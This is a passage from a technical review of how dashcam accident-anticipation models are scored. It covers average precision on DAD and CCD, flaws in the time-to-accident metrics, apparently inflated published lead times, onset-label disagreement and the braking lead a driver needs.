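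Better image features probably don't explain much of the improvement. Computer vision advanced a great deal between 2016 and 2025, but both systems still describe the frames and road users with VGG-16, which belongs to the same family of networks that Chan and colleagues used. Both use a newer object detector, which may help a little. Adding more information about the scene doesn't seem to have been enough by itself in earlier work. Liao and colleagues estimated the distance of every road user from the camera and used VGG-16 for the rest, and Liu and colleagues list that system at 60.8%.

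LATTE's new components don't fully account for the jump either. Zhang and colleagues removed each of the three main ones in turn and retested the model on DAD. AP fell to between 84.78% and 87.33%, but even the weakest version was ten points above the 2016 system and almost 14 above the best rival in their tables. Perhaps any two of the components are enough. Otherwise, much of the gain must come from something all the versions share, such as the training settings or the preparation of the clips. The paper doesn't include a version with none of the three, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

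Shorter training is one such shared setting. Zhang and colleagues trained for 15 epochs and Liu and colleagues for 30, far fewer than the 60 or 70 used for DSTA and UString. The new models may therefore have avoided the late drop in AP. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older models reached only about 72% even at their best checkpoints.

Progress on DAD since 2016 is therefore better estimated at about 17 points than at the 43 that tables in recent papers imply. Not all newer models come close to 90%. *NSF-HRPT* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.5% and describes its results on real videos as near the state of the art. The highest competing score in its comparison is 69.2%, and it omits LATTE's score, although it cites the LATTE paper elsewhere. The model is more interesting than this ranking suggests, because it was trained without any real accident videos and provides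 some of the best evidence about CCD.

### Why are scores on CCD so close to 100%?

CCD has left little room for improvement from the start. In the paper that introduced it, Bao and colleagues reported 99.6% for the 2016 method and 99.5% for their own. A year later, Karim and colleagues also reached 99.6% and remarked that performance on CCD seemed to have saturated. Liu and colleagues report 99.8%.

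A single clip can lower a model's AP by more than the whole difference between the 2016 method and the newest ones. Suppose a model ranks all 300 accidents in the test set above 599 of the 600 normal clips but gives the remaining normal clip the highest score. Its AP would be 98.2%. If that clip instead ranked halfway down the list of accidents, AP would be 99.8%.

CCD has about two and a half times as many clips as DAD, but that isn't the main reason scores are higher on CCD. When Karim and colleagues drew a random subset of CCD the size of DAD, their network still scored 98.51%. They suggest that CCD's accidents are easier to anticipate because more of them involve the camera car and the vehicles change more in size and position.

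Models that score above 99% on CCD may be recognising whether a clip comes from YouTube or BDD100K instead of detecting danger. The crash clips, from YouTube, are mostly of low quality, and the normal clips, from BDD100K, are mostly of high quality. *VAGNet* gives this difference as the likely reason for the scores and leaves CCD out of its tests.

Researchers could easily test this explanation by giving a model only the first frame of each clip, since no crash in CCD starts in the first three seconds. A near-perfect score would show that the model was using something other than the approaching accident. Researchers could also add ordinary driving videos from YouTube to the negative clips and check whether the false alarm rate rose. None of the papers discussed here reports either experiment, so the explanation remains an inference from how the dataset was built.

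Some indirect evidence supports this. Karim and colleagues' network was nearly perfect on CCD, but when they trained it on CCD and tested it on DAD, it scored 35.74%, almost exactly the score for always raising the alarm. A network that had learned to tell YouTube clips from BDD100K clips would be expected to do this badly on DAD, because all of DAD's clips come from the same group of videos.

But training on DAD and testing on CCD failed too, with an AP of 35.99% against a floor of 33.3%. DAD offers no such shortcut, so these networks must transfer badly for other reasons. One is that the traffic differs. *Learning from the Unseen* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes DAD as subtropical city streets and CCD as mostly open roads in temperate places. Another may be that Karim and colleagues used ready-made features, which different teams had produced with different object detectors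 for the two datasets. A network trained on one set of features could fail on the other even if it had learned to recognize real signs of danger.

The strongest evidence against the source explanation comes from a model by Zhao and colleagues, which was trained entirely on crashes and near-crashes in the driving simulator CARLA. The model estimates where each road user will move and how soon a collision will follow, and it assigns a higher risk when the predicted collision is closer and the estimate more certain. It scored 99.2% on CCD without further training. Adding depth estimates and object outlines from two general-purpose vision models raised the score to 99.9%.

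This model was not trained on CCD clips, so it could not have learned that YouTube clips contain crashes. Image quality could still have affected its risk scores, but blurry footage would more plausibly make its estimates less certain, which would lower the scores for crash clips rather than raise them. The result suggests that CCD's positive and negative clips differ enough in what happens on the road for a model to separate them without using their source.

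The normal clips may be part of the reason. DAD takes both kinds of clip from the same videos, so a model has to tell dangerous moments from merely busy ones, whereas many of the BDD100K clips in CCD are presumably uneventful. The same simulation-trained model scored between 56.7% and 68.5% on DAD, which fits the idea that DAD's clips are harder to separate.

Both explanations could be true. A model trained on CCD may well use the difference in image quality even if the traffic alone would have been enough. Either way, a score of 99% on CCD shows that a model can tell crash videos from ordinary driving videos from another collection, which is much easier than picking out the dangerous moments within one drive.

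## How is earliness scored?

AP does not measure how early an alarm comes, so most papers also report a figure in seconds, usually the mean time-to-accident (mTTA). In recent tables, mTTA on DAD rises from 1.34 seconds for the 2016 system to 4.59 seconds for the 2026 model by Liu and colleagues. An mTTA of 4.59 seconds is impossible on DAD, because even an alarm in the first frame of a clip comes only 4.5 seconds before the accident, so the figure probably reflects a scoring error. A more basic problem is that a model can get a high mTTA by raising the alarm at everything.

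### From one alarm to an average

For a single positive clip, with the alarm at frame t and the accident at frame y,

TTA = (y − t) ÷ frames per second

A test set has many positive clips, and researchers can set the threshold anywhere, so they have to decide how to average.

The simplest choice is to fix the threshold at 0.5 and average TTA over the clips. The survey by Fang and colleagues lists this as a common measure. Unlike AP, it depends on the scale of the risk scores. Suppose a model's scores peak at 0.4 in every accident clip and at 0.1 in every clip without an accident. Its AP is 100%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it never raises an alarm.

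TTA@R80 avoids this problem. Researchers lower the threshold until the model catches 80% of the accidents, then average TTA at that threshold. Karim and colleagues consider 80% a reasonably good recall, given how serious a missed accident is, and they also report the precision at that threshold. One drawback is that researchers find the threshold using the labels of the test clips, whereas a carmaker would have to set it before the car goes on the road.

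mTTA combines many thresholds. Zeng, Chou and colleagues, in *Agent-Centric Risk Assessment*, plotted TTA against recall in 2017 and averaged it across the recall levels, calling the result average time-to-accident (ATTA). Liu and colleagues instead average over the thresholds themselves:

mTTA = ∫₀¹ TTA(a) da

where TTA(a) is the average lead at threshold a. Several papers write only mTTA = E[TTA], the expected value of TTA, a formula that fits either method.

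*VAGNet* describes mTTA as a more accurate assessment of early prediction than TTA at a fixed threshold. mTTA spares researchers from choosing a threshold arbitrarily, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as those so low that most ordinary clips set off the alarm. These low thresholds tend to have the longest leads. Bao and colleagues report that on DAD, the average lead of their model, UString, rises from 0.59 seconds at 10% recall to 1.07 at 50%, 1.56 at 80% and 1.99 at 90%.

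### What happens to the missed accidents?

This hypothetical example uses three positive clips cut like those in DAD, with the accident starting at frame 91. In clip A, the motorbike clip, the risk score reaches 0.2 at frame 30 and 0.5 at frame 55 but never reaches 0.9. In clip B, a lorry drifts across the centre line in plain view, and the score climbs early. In clip C, a car shoots out from behind a parked van, and the score climbs late.

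| Threshold | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C | Mean over caught accidents | Mean with misses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.05 s | 3.95 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 0.5 | 1.8 s | 3.0 s | 0.6 s | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.9 | Missed | 2.4 s | Missed | 2.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Mean (mTTA) | | | | 2.4 s | 1.87 s |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 delays one alarm and prevents the other two. The mean lead time over detected accidents still rises from 1.8 to 2.4 seconds, because the clips with the shortest lead times are no longer included.

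An improvement to the model can also lower the score. Suppose the model now catches clip C at the 0.9 threshold as well, 0.3 seconds before the accident, and nothing else changes. The mean over caught accidents at that threshold falls from 2.4 to 1.35 seconds, and mTTA falls from 2.4 to 2.05 seconds. If misses are counted as zero, mTTA rises slightly, from 1.87 to 1.9 seconds.

Averaging over recall instead of thresholds also requires choosing which threshold to use when several give the same recall. The model catches all three accidents at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, so 100% recall has two different lead times. Using 0.5 for that recall level gives an mTTA of 2.1 seconds over caught accidents, and using 0.2 gives 2.7. The original alarms in the table can therefore produce an mTTA of 1.87, 2.1, 2.4 or 2.7 seconds.

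Chan and colleagues average only over caught accidents, and *FLaRA* (2026), an anticipation model, does the same at each threshold before averaging over recall. *Global Feature Aggregation for Accident Anticipation* (2020) describes an average over all positive videos, which requires a value for missed accidents, presumably zero.

Bao and colleagues must have averaged TTA over only the caught accidents, although they define TTA as zero when the alarm comes too late, which suggests that they count misses. They report an average of 0.59 seconds at 10% recall. If they had counted the missed 90% of accidents as zero, the average would have been at most 0.45 seconds, even with an alarm in the first frame of every caught clip.

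Averaging over only the caught accidents is a reasonable way to describe how much warning a driver gets when there is an alarm, as long as the recall is reported too. Chan and colleagues report 1.86 seconds at 80% recall, which comes to about 1.5 seconds across all the accidents in the test set if missed accidents count as zero. Readers can't make the same conversion for mTTA over caught accidents, because it has no single recall.

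### Raising the alarm at the first frame

A model that outputs a risk score of 1 at every frame of every video raises the alarm at frame 1 at any threshold. On DAD, this gives it an mTTA of 4.5 seconds, the highest possible value, although its AP is only the base rate. Counting missed accidents as zero seconds doesn't lower its mTTA, because the model misses no accidents.

Liu and colleagues unintentionally built something very close to this. The stripped-down version of their model whose AP on CCD fell to the base rate had an mTTA of 5.00 seconds, the full length of a clip, compared with 4.29 seconds for the complete model. Of the five reduced versions they tested, four had a higher mTTA than the complete model and all five had a lower AP. They concluded that a higher mTTA alone is not necessarily better.

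When researchers average over thresholds, even rescaling the scores can lengthen the measured lead time. Suppose a clip's risk score is 0.25 from the first frame until the accident 4.5 seconds later. The alarm comes immediately at the lowest quarter of the thresholds and never at the rest, so if misses count as zero, mTTA is a quarter of 4.5 seconds, or about 1.1 seconds. Replacing every score with its square root raises 0.25 to 0.5 and doubles mTTA to 2.25 seconds, although the ranking of the clips and AP stay the same. Averaging over recall avoids this because rescaling doesn't change which alarms come at a given recall.

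In their survey, Fang and colleagues object to TTA for a different reason. A single frame at the threshold is enough to set it, so it can't reflect whether the score stays high afterwards. They point to the uncertainty measures that Bao and colleagues report alongside TTA, but these wouldn't expose a model that always raises the alarm. One of them, the mean aleatoric uncertainty, is meant to capture noise in the input. For a risk score p, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 1, so a model that outputs 1 at every frame would appear perfectly certain. UString's uncertainty on DAD was also lower at the last checkpoint (0.029), where the AP was 53.7%, than at the checkpoint with the best AP (0.073).

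### Bao and colleagues' warning

Bao and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model can have a very high TTA when a large share of its alarms are false, and they called a high TTA "meaningless" without a high AP. They therefore reported TTA mainly for the checkpoint with the highest AP, so that both figures describe the version of the model that best separates accident clips from normal ones.

As an exception, the comparison of UString with older systems on DAD used the last checkpoint. Results differ greatly between the two checkpoints. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Accident Anticipation on DAD (test)*, lists both, along with results for DSTA, the 2021 system by Karim and colleagues.

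| System and checkpoint | AP | mTTA | TTA@R80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UString, last | 53.7% | 3.53 s | |
| UString, best AP | 72.22% | 1.33 s | 1.56 s |
| DSTA, best AP | 72.34% | 1.50 s | 1.81 s |

UString's average lead time falls by more than two seconds when its developers' own remedy is applied to it. In their introduction, Bao and colleagues state that the model anticipates accidents 3.53 seconds ahead on average, and in the next sentence that it can achieve an AP of 72.22%. No single version of UString achieved both results. They attribute the AP to a "best precision setting", but a reader could easily assume that the two results belong together.

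Kataoka, Suzuki and colleagues gave a similar warning earlier, in *Anticipating Traffic Accidents with Adaptive Loss and Large-scale Incident DB* (2018). They tracked lead and precision during training and found long leads in the early epochs, when precision was still low. They considered the lead worth evaluating only once precision had reached a certain level, after about 20 epochs in their experiment. This may be because a barely trained network gives almost every frame a similar score, so if it reaches a threshold at all, it does so near the start of the clip.

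Reporting TTA at the best AP makes it harder for indiscriminate alarms to pass as early prediction, but the average still includes low thresholds. Readers also have to check which checkpoint each paper used. The comparison by Liu and colleagues lists UString at 53.7% AP and 3.53 seconds, both from its last checkpoint. Comparing that time with DSTA's 1.50 seconds would suggest that DSTA warns much later than UString, but at their best checkpoints DSTA warns slightly earlier. TTA@R80 reported with its precision is easier to interpret because both numbers describe one threshold. Setting a limit on false alarms before measuring the warning time would be stricter still.

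### Training a model to warn early

Earliness also entered the training itself. The weighting of errors described earlier, which favours frames close to the accident, goes by the name of exponential loss. Chan and colleagues wrote it as

weight = e^(−max(0, y − t))

Some researchers reasoned that the penalty for failing to anticipate an accident should be larger just before it happens than long before. Kataoka and colleagues objected that this weighting doesn't encourage early alarms at all, but Karim and colleagues attributed their model's early alarms to this kind of weighting.

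The units may explain the disagreement. Kataoka and colleagues measure y − t in frames, so an error five frames before the accident has 0.7% of the full weight and an error 20 frames before has practically none. Bao and colleagues divide by the frame rate to get seconds. On DAD, 20 frames is one second, so the same error keeps 37% of its weight. Training in seconds therefore rewards a network for raising its score a second or two before the accident, while training in frames hardly does. The 2016 formula doesn't divide by the frame rate, although Chan and colleagues may have done so in practice.

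Kataoka and colleagues proposed to move the weighting earlier as training progresses. In their simpler version, Loss for Early Anticipation (LEA), the stretch of frames with full weight grows by three frames per epoch. Their preferred version, AdaLEA, adapts to what the network has already learned:

weight = e^(−max(0, d − F·Φ − γ))

Here d is the number of frames left before the accident, F is the frame rate, Φ is the network's average lead in seconds in the previous epoch, and γ is a small margin, set to five frames. At 20 frames per second, if the network warned two seconds ahead on average in the last epoch, every frame within 45 frames of the accident has full weight in the current one. The margin puts the target a quarter of a second beyond the lead the network has just achieved. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and moves on to harder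 ones.

This loss penalizes alarms only in negative clips. An alarm at the first frame of a positive clip is not penalized, and it raises Φ, which extends the full weight to earlier frames in the next epoch.

The cleanest test of AdaLEA on DAD compares the same network trained with two different losses. The exponential loss gave an AP of 51.7% and an average lead of 3.02 seconds, while AdaLEA gave 52.3% and 3.43 seconds. (Kataoka and colleagues call the lead "average time-to-collision", although it isn't calculated by dividing distance by speed.) AP didn't fall, which suggests that the extra 0.4 seconds didn't come only from more false alarms. But an AP of 52% is low, in the same range as that of UString's last checkpoint, where most of the lead depended on poor precision.

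They also replaced the exponential loss in the 2016 system with AdaLEA and got an AP of 49.2% and a lead of 2.80 seconds, compared with 48.1% and 1.34 seconds for the original. That comparison is weaker because they took the original's scores from the paper by Zeng and colleagues, which is also the source of the 48.1% that later papers keep copying.

AdaLEA had a much larger effect on their own dataset, the Near-miss Incident DataBase (NIDB), which has 4,594 videos of near misses filmed from vehicles and 1,650 videos without a near miss. It raised the average lead from 2.85 to 4.72 seconds and AP from 94.2% to 96.3%. A network whose frame features were also trained on NIDB reached an average lead of 4.81 seconds and an AP of 99.1%. Each clip is 100 frames long and ends with the incident. If the clips run at 20 frames per second, as DAD's do, they last five seconds, and a lead of 4.81 seconds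 means the alarm came about 0.2 seconds into the clip.

It's hard to believe that a network could foresee a collision that early. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that near misses are associated with certain situations, such as crossroads or rain, so a network can partly solve the task by recognising the situation. When they required it to identify the type of road user causing the danger (cyclist, pedestrian or vehicle), AP dropped to 62.1% and the lead to 3.65 seconds. Much of the longer lead on the easier task may therefore come from recognising risky places, which is useful to a driver but isn't the same as anticipating a particular accident.

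Liu and colleagues reward earliness more directly, because the reward their model receives for a correct decision shrinks exponentially as the clip goes on. On A3D, multiplying the reward setting by ten raised mTTA from 4.60 to 4.77 seconds and lowered AP from 95.7% to 93.6%. Dividing it by ten lowered mTTA to 4.47 seconds and raised AP to 96.2%. Across this whole range, mTTA rises by 0.3 seconds and AP falls by 2.6 points. Always raising the alarm scores about 90.5% on this version of A3D, so the loss is more than a quarter of the roughly 9.5 points a model could possibly gain above that baseline.

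### Leads longer than the clips allow

The accident's position in each clip limits how early a model can predict it, to 4.5 seconds ahead on DAD and between three and five seconds ahead on CCD. If the crashes in CCD are evenly spread over that range, its limit averages about 4.0 seconds. The limit is also 4.0 seconds in Bao and colleagues' trimmed version of A3D, where the accident starts after 80 frames at 20 frames per second.

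| Dataset | Longest possible average lead | Published mTTA above it |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | 4.5 s | 4.59 s (Liu and colleagues) |
| A3D, as cut by Bao and colleagues | 4.0 s | 4.92 s (UString), 4.41 s (2016 system) |
| CCD | About 4.0 s | 4.74 s (UString), 4.52 s (2016 system), 4.53 s (LATTE), 4.29 s (Liu and colleagues) |

The limits for DAD and A3D apply to every clip, so they hold for any choice of thresholds. Bao and colleagues' short description of A3D could also mean that each accident occurs somewhere within the last 20 frames. That would raise the average limit to about 4.5 seconds, still well below 4.92.

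The limit for CCD is slightly less exact. With 300 crashes in the test set, chance would move the average by only a few hundredths of a second. Leaving out missed crashes could raise the average more, if a model caught the crashes that come late in their clips and missed the early ones. But even a model that raised every alarm at the first frame, and caught the crashes strictly in order from latest to earliest, would have an mTTA of 4.5 seconds when averaged over recall. Three of the four values in the table are higher.

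The likeliest cause is an error in converting leads to seconds. A scoring program may first express each lead as a share of the time before the accident, so that an alarm at the first frame counts as 100% wherever the accident begins. If the program then multiplies by the length of the whole clip, the result is

reported lead = (y − t) ÷ y × 5 seconds

This inflates every lead by 11% on DAD and by 25% on A3D. Without the inflation, the 4.59 seconds on DAD becomes 4.13, the 4.92 on A3D becomes 3.94, and the 4.74 on CCD becomes roughly 3.8, all of which are possible. The inflation is also consistent with the result for the broken version of Liu and colleagues' model on CCD. That version scored exactly 5.00, although an alarm at the first frame comes only about four seconds before the crash on average.

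This explanation is probable but not certain, because a program that measured each lead to the end of the clip instead of the start of the accident would produce similar values. Either way, the fault seems to lie in the scoring rather than in one model, since Bao and colleagues' figures for the 2016 system on A3D and CCD are also too high. Such a fault could easily spread through reused code, and Karim, Li and colleagues acknowledge on their code page that they adopted parts of their program from UString.

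Published papers gave the correct limit of 4.5 seconds. Kataoka and colleagues described DAD's videos as 4.5 seconds long and remarked that a lead of 3.01 seconds seemed close to saturation. In Zeng and colleagues' sketch explaining ATTA, the curve reaches a maximum of 4.5 seconds.

The error may not matter much when comparing models on DAD or A3D. If every team used the same faulty conversion, all the leads are too long by the same factor and the models' ranking is unchanged. On CCD the factor varies from clip to clip. The error lengthens the lead by two-thirds for a crash three seconds into the clip and not at all for one at the very end, so two models that are early on different crashes could swap ranks. On any of the datasets, it would be unfair to compare a correctly scored model with one whose leads are inflated.

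Liu and colleagues list UString on CCD at 3.74 seconds, exactly one second less than the 4.74 that Bao and colleagues reported. This could be a typing error or the result of a rerun. It doesn't look like a systematic correction, because other figures differ by other amounts. Liu and colleagues' figure for the 2016 system is 1.44 seconds lower than Bao and colleagues' figure, and their figure for UString on A3D is 3.24 seconds instead of 4.92. Their own result of 4.29 seconds is better than 3.74 but worse than 4.74, so the ranking depends on which UString figure is used.

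Even the corrected leads are remarkably long. A lead of 4.13 seconds on DAD means that the average alarm comes less than 0.4 seconds after the clip begins. LATTE's published lead of 4.49 seconds, just within the limit, becomes 4.04 if the same correction applies. Low thresholds probably account for part of this. In one of Liu and colleagues' example clips, with a threshold of 0.5 and a sudden crash, their model raises the alarm only late. mTTA also gives full credit to an alarm in the first half-second, when the model has seen about ten frames of traffic, whether or not anything dangerous had begun to happen in them.

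## When does an early alarm count as a warning?

Standard TTA counts the first alarm in a crash clip as a warning, whatever set it off. Zhao and colleagues object that the alarm may be unrelated to the crash. If a model raises an alarm at a harmless parked van and a different car hits the camera car four seconds later, the model is credited with a four-second lead even though the alarm was false. They attribute published leads of more than three seconds to such cases.

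*RiskProp* gives an example from a real video. At frame 70 a vehicle appears at the side, and the risk score of a conventionally trained model rises above the threshold. But the actual danger is the vehicle ahead, which gets critically close only around frame 90. Standard TTA would be about 20 frames longer for this model than for one that responded only once the real hazard developed.

### Counting from the anomaly onset

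Zhao and colleagues start counting warnings at the anomaly onset, the labelled moment when the abnormal behaviour leading to the accident first appears. They split each accident video at that point into two clips. The part before the onset is a negative clip, so any alarm there is a false alarm. The part from the onset to the accident is the positive clip. Only an alarm in the positive clip earns lead time, and a missed accident gets a lead time of zero seconds.

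Under this rule, a model's average lead can't exceed the average time between onset and accident. That is 1.86 seconds on CAP-DATA and 1.66 seconds on DADA-2000. (It is a coincidence that Chan and colleagues also reported a lead of 1.86 seconds on DAD.)

Three seconds into an invented eight-second clip, the camera car passes a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. At 6.2 seconds a van starts to pull out of a parking space, and annotators label this moment as the onset. The car and the van collide at 8 seconds. Four models process the clip with the same alarm threshold.

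| Model | When the risk score is at or above the threshold | Standard TTA | TTA from onset | False alarm before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Briefly at 3.0 s, then from 6.8 s | 5.0 s | 1.2 s | Yes |
| B | From 6.8 s | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | No |
| C | Briefly at 3.0 s only | 5.0 s | 0 s | Yes |
| D | From 3.0 s until the crash | 5.0 s | 1.8 s | Yes |

Model B has the worst standard TTA of the four, although it is the only one that reacts to the van and not to the pedestrian. The onset rule lowers A to B's level and gives C no credit. But it still ranks D above B, because D's score is already above the threshold when the positive clip begins. A model that always raises the alarm would do as well as D.

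The rule therefore works only with a limit on false alarms, which Zhao and colleagues also impose. Without a limit, the model from Hicsonmez and colleagues had an average lead after onset of 1.82 seconds on CAP-DATA, almost the maximum. When they capped the false alarm rate at 10%, the average fell to 1.13 seconds.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also propose a measure that would catch model D directly. Their Separation Score compares the average risk score before and after the onset:

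Separation Score = (1 − average risk before onset + average risk after onset) ÷ 2

A model that outputs 1 at every frame gets a Separation Score of 0.5, as does one that always outputs 0. On CAP-DATA, the paper's model had an average risk score of 0.34 before the onset and 0.79 after it, for a Separation Score of 0.72. One weakness of the metric is that it depends on the scale of the risk scores. Halving every risk score would lower the model's Separation Score to 0.61, even though the ranking of the frames would not change.

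Papers that adopt the onset rule may still treat missed accidents differently. *RiskProp* has the same two lead authors as the paper by Zhao and colleagues, but it averages the lead only over accidents that the model caught. Both papers tested DSTA on CAP-DATA with the same limit on false alarms, and its lead was 0.80 seconds in the earlier paper and 0.89 in *RiskProp*. Leaving out missed accidents would raise the average, but it may not explain the whole difference because the researchers retrained DSTA for *RiskProp*.

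### When would a person react?

Researchers can also ask people when they would act, instead of labelling the traffic. For *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) recruited ten annotators certified in defensive driving. The annotators watched collisions involving the camera car and marked when they would start to take defensive action. The researchers then took the median of the ten answers for each collision.

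Across 726 collisions, the median alert time was 1.70 seconds before impact and the mean was 1.81. In 90% of the collisions, the alert came between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds before impact. The researchers suspect that people who reacted even earlier were responding to normal variation in traffic.

They then measured how long before the crash three models raised an alarm, using a threshold of 0.8. The median was 3.0 seconds for their own model (BADAS-Open), 6.2 seconds for UString and 7.5 seconds for DSTA. Some of the older models' alarms came as much as 14 seconds before the crash.

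The leads of six or seven seconds are very unlikely to come from predicting the crashes, because other results in the same paper show that the models did about as well as chance at identifying which videos lead to one. On a test set from Nexar, in which half the videos show a collision or near miss, UString had an AP of 48% and DSTA 53%. Random scores would get about 50%.

The medians make the comparison between models look more exact than it is, because a threshold of 0.8 may be strict for one model and lax for another. Comparing lead times at the same false alarm rate would have been fairer.

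Goldshmidt and colleagues, who worked at Nexar and developed a commercial version of the model, describe BADAS-Open's timing as close to what drivers need. Its timing is more plausible than that of the other two, but its median lead is 1.3 seconds longer than the human median, so many of its alarms must have come before the annotators saw a reason to act. The researchers acknowledge that every method they tested predicts too early to some degree, and that these early predictions would be false alerts in a real car.

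The training labels seem to be part of the reason the alarms come so early. When the researchers labelled only the last second before a collision as positive, the model's mTTA was 3.1 seconds. It rose to 3.9 seconds with a 1.5-second window and 4.6 with a 2-second window. Precision fell from 79% with the shortest window to 74% with the longest. Even with the one-second window, the average alarm came about two seconds before the period labelled positive. The low thresholds in mTTA probably account for some of this gap.

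Human alert times can also serve as targets. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that watch live video, requires one warning in each Nexar driving video and labels the right moment for that warning separately from the collision. With such a target, an earlier alarm is not necessarily better.

### Disagreement over when danger begins

The onset rule is reliable only if the onset labels are accurate. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their model with four clips from CAP-DATA, and they report that the onset label comes too early in two of them and too late in a third. An error of half a second would be more than a quarter of the average time between onset and accident.

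Other evidence suggests that errors of this size are common. For *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), annotators marked conflicts between road users in long traffic recordings, starting each one at the earliest visible behaviour that belonged to it. They agreed on who was involved 93% of the time, but their start times differed by a median of 1.3 seconds, which is most of the 1.86 seconds available on CAP-DATA. Labels in crash videos may well be more consistent, because annotators can work back from the impact, while many traffic conflicts don't end in a crash.

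A check of DoTA was more reassuring. *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models* (2025) trained a model on the dataset and manually reviewed the clips on which the model made the most errors. Some had badly wrong onset times, but the paper corrected only about 1% of all clips. The same procedure found no significant inconsistencies in DADA-2000. However, it can find only labels that are wrong enough to make a model fail badly, and an error of half a second probably wouldn't do that.

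Combining several people's answers reduces the noise, but researchers still have to choose a method. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, also collected ten alert times for each video. They considered these so subjective that they used the second-latest answer instead of the median. Suppose ten people would react 3.4, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.6 seconds before impact. The median is 1.8 seconds and the second-latest answer is 1.1, so an alarm 1.5 seconds before impact would be late if judged by the median but premature if judged by the second-latest answer.

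More fundamentally, onset labels don't all mean the same thing. DADA-2000 marks the start of an anomaly when the crashing object comes into view, but Yao and colleagues note that viewers' gaze could reach the anomaly one to two seconds later. If the label comes before people notice anything, the onset rule is too lenient, because it accepts an alarm triggered merely by a vehicle appearing.

DoTA and MM-AU instead mark the moment when the accident becomes inevitable. If annotators applied that definition literally, the onset rule would count every alarm early enough to prevent the accident as false, which would be far too strict. Zhao and colleagues describe the onset as the earliest moment that people find predictive of the accident, and they rechecked the labels they used. The actual labels probably fall between the two definitions.

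Researchers disagree about what DAD's single label marks. Goldshmidt and colleagues write that it marks the start of abnormal behaviour, whereas Yao and colleagues write that it marks the crash.

Some researchers have responded by training without onset labels. Hicsonmez and colleagues treat the last two seconds before every accident as dangerous, and *RiskProp* uses only the time of the collision. *RiskProp* also reports results on CAP-DATA for its full method trained with each of three kinds of label. The average lead was 1.20 seconds with onset labels, 1.20 with a fixed two-second window and 1.21 with the collision time alone. Training with onset labels therefore did not increase the average lead, at least with this method, but both teams still depend on those labels for scoring.

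The Nexar test videos have no onset labels, so Hicsonmez and colleagues set the onset to two seconds before each accident. This is consistent and takes little effort, but it gives the same onset time to a child running out from behind a bus and a lorry that drifts across the road for four seconds.

### Foresight or luck?

A model might also detect something that the annotators missed. The camera car may be going too fast for a bend, or following too closely, well before anyone behaves abnormally. *RiskProp* itself lists lane drift, delayed reactions and unsafe following distances among the early signs that a model should learn. Under the onset rule, an alarm raised at one of these signs before the labelled onset would count as a false alarm.

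Nobody can tell from a single clip whether an early alarm was foresight or luck, but a comparison across many clips could help. Suppose a model raises an alarm in 30 of 100 four-second stretches that end at an anomaly onset. Researchers could match each stretch with one from an accident-free drive with a similar road, speed and traffic. If the model raised an alarm in 30 of those too, its early alarms would contain no information about the coming accidents. If it raised only 10, about 20 of the 30 early alarms would reflect real signs of a coming accident, although the comparison wouldn't show which 20.

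If researchers match speed and road layout in the comparison, a model that relies on them will seem to have been right by chance. If they don't, the model may get credit for recognising dangerous places in general. Drivers might want to know about those places, but probably not through an alarm that means "brake now".

A more direct test is to remove the hazard and see whether the alarm goes away. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026), in *BADAS-3.0*, apply a similar test to models that plan a car's path. They simulated 356 collision scenarios based on Euro NCAP's tests and made a twin of each without the hazard. A model passes a pair only if its plan avoids the collision and doesn't brake hard or swerve in the twin. A control plan that always brakes firmly avoided every collision but passed none of the pairs, because it also braked in every twin.

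The same test would work for alarms. In the invented clip with the van, model A would still raise its first alarm if the van were deleted, which would show that the van had not caused it. Real footage is harder to edit, so for 89 real incidents the researchers took the twin from an earlier part of the same video, before the hazard became visible. They used human alert times to decide when the hazard became visible, so these twins can't show whether a model detected the danger before people did.

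Heatmaps offer a third kind of evidence. In their paper on BADAS-2.0, an earlier model in the series, Goldshmidt and colleagues note that a single risk score doesn't show which object triggered an alert, and they add maps that highlight the parts of the picture that influenced it. If the map for an early alarm highlights the pedestrian but the crash involves the van, the alarm was right only by luck. A map that highlights the van is weaker evidence that the alarm was a real warning, because the model may respond to every parked van. Heatmaps also can't pinpoint a cue such as excessive speed, which has no single location in the picture.

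### How much lead does a driver need?

The useful lead depends on speed, braking and the time a driver takes to react. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at constant speed, the warning has to come at least this long before the impact would happen:

lead needed = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The second term is half the time it takes to stop, because a braking car covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. A reasonable deceleration is 6 m/s², which Goldshmidt and colleagues use in the BADAS-3.0 benchmark to define the "last-chance instant", the last moment at which braking at that rate avoids the collision. They treat anything above 8.8 m/s² as more than a car can manage. The table below uses the one-second reaction time from the US braking tests.

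| Speed | Braking alone | With one second to react |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.7 s | 1.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.2 s | 2.2 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 2.3 s | 3.3 s |

The one second is a convention for testing cars and doesn't measure how quickly drivers respond. A driver looking at a phone would presumably take longer, and the lead needed would grow by the same amount. Other crashes differ from this simple case, such as when an oncoming car leaves less distance for braking or when a driver has time to steer around an obstacle but not to stop.

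By this estimate, a lead of 1.86 seconds, the highest possible average on CAP-DATA under the onset rule, isn't enough for a driver to stop from 50 km/h. The car would still hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h, though the crash would be much milder.

The human annotators marked when they would begin to act, so their median of 1.70 seconds before impact leaves out the time another driver would need to respond to a warning. A skilled driver who braked at that moment could stop from 50 km/h with half a second to spare, but a driver who only heard an alarm then would start braking a second later and hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. For an ordinary driver to brake when the annotators would have, the alarm has to come about 2.7 seconds before impact. BADAS-Open's median of 3.0 seconds therefore looks much less premature, provided that its early alarms are triggered by signs of the coming accident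 and aren't just lucky.

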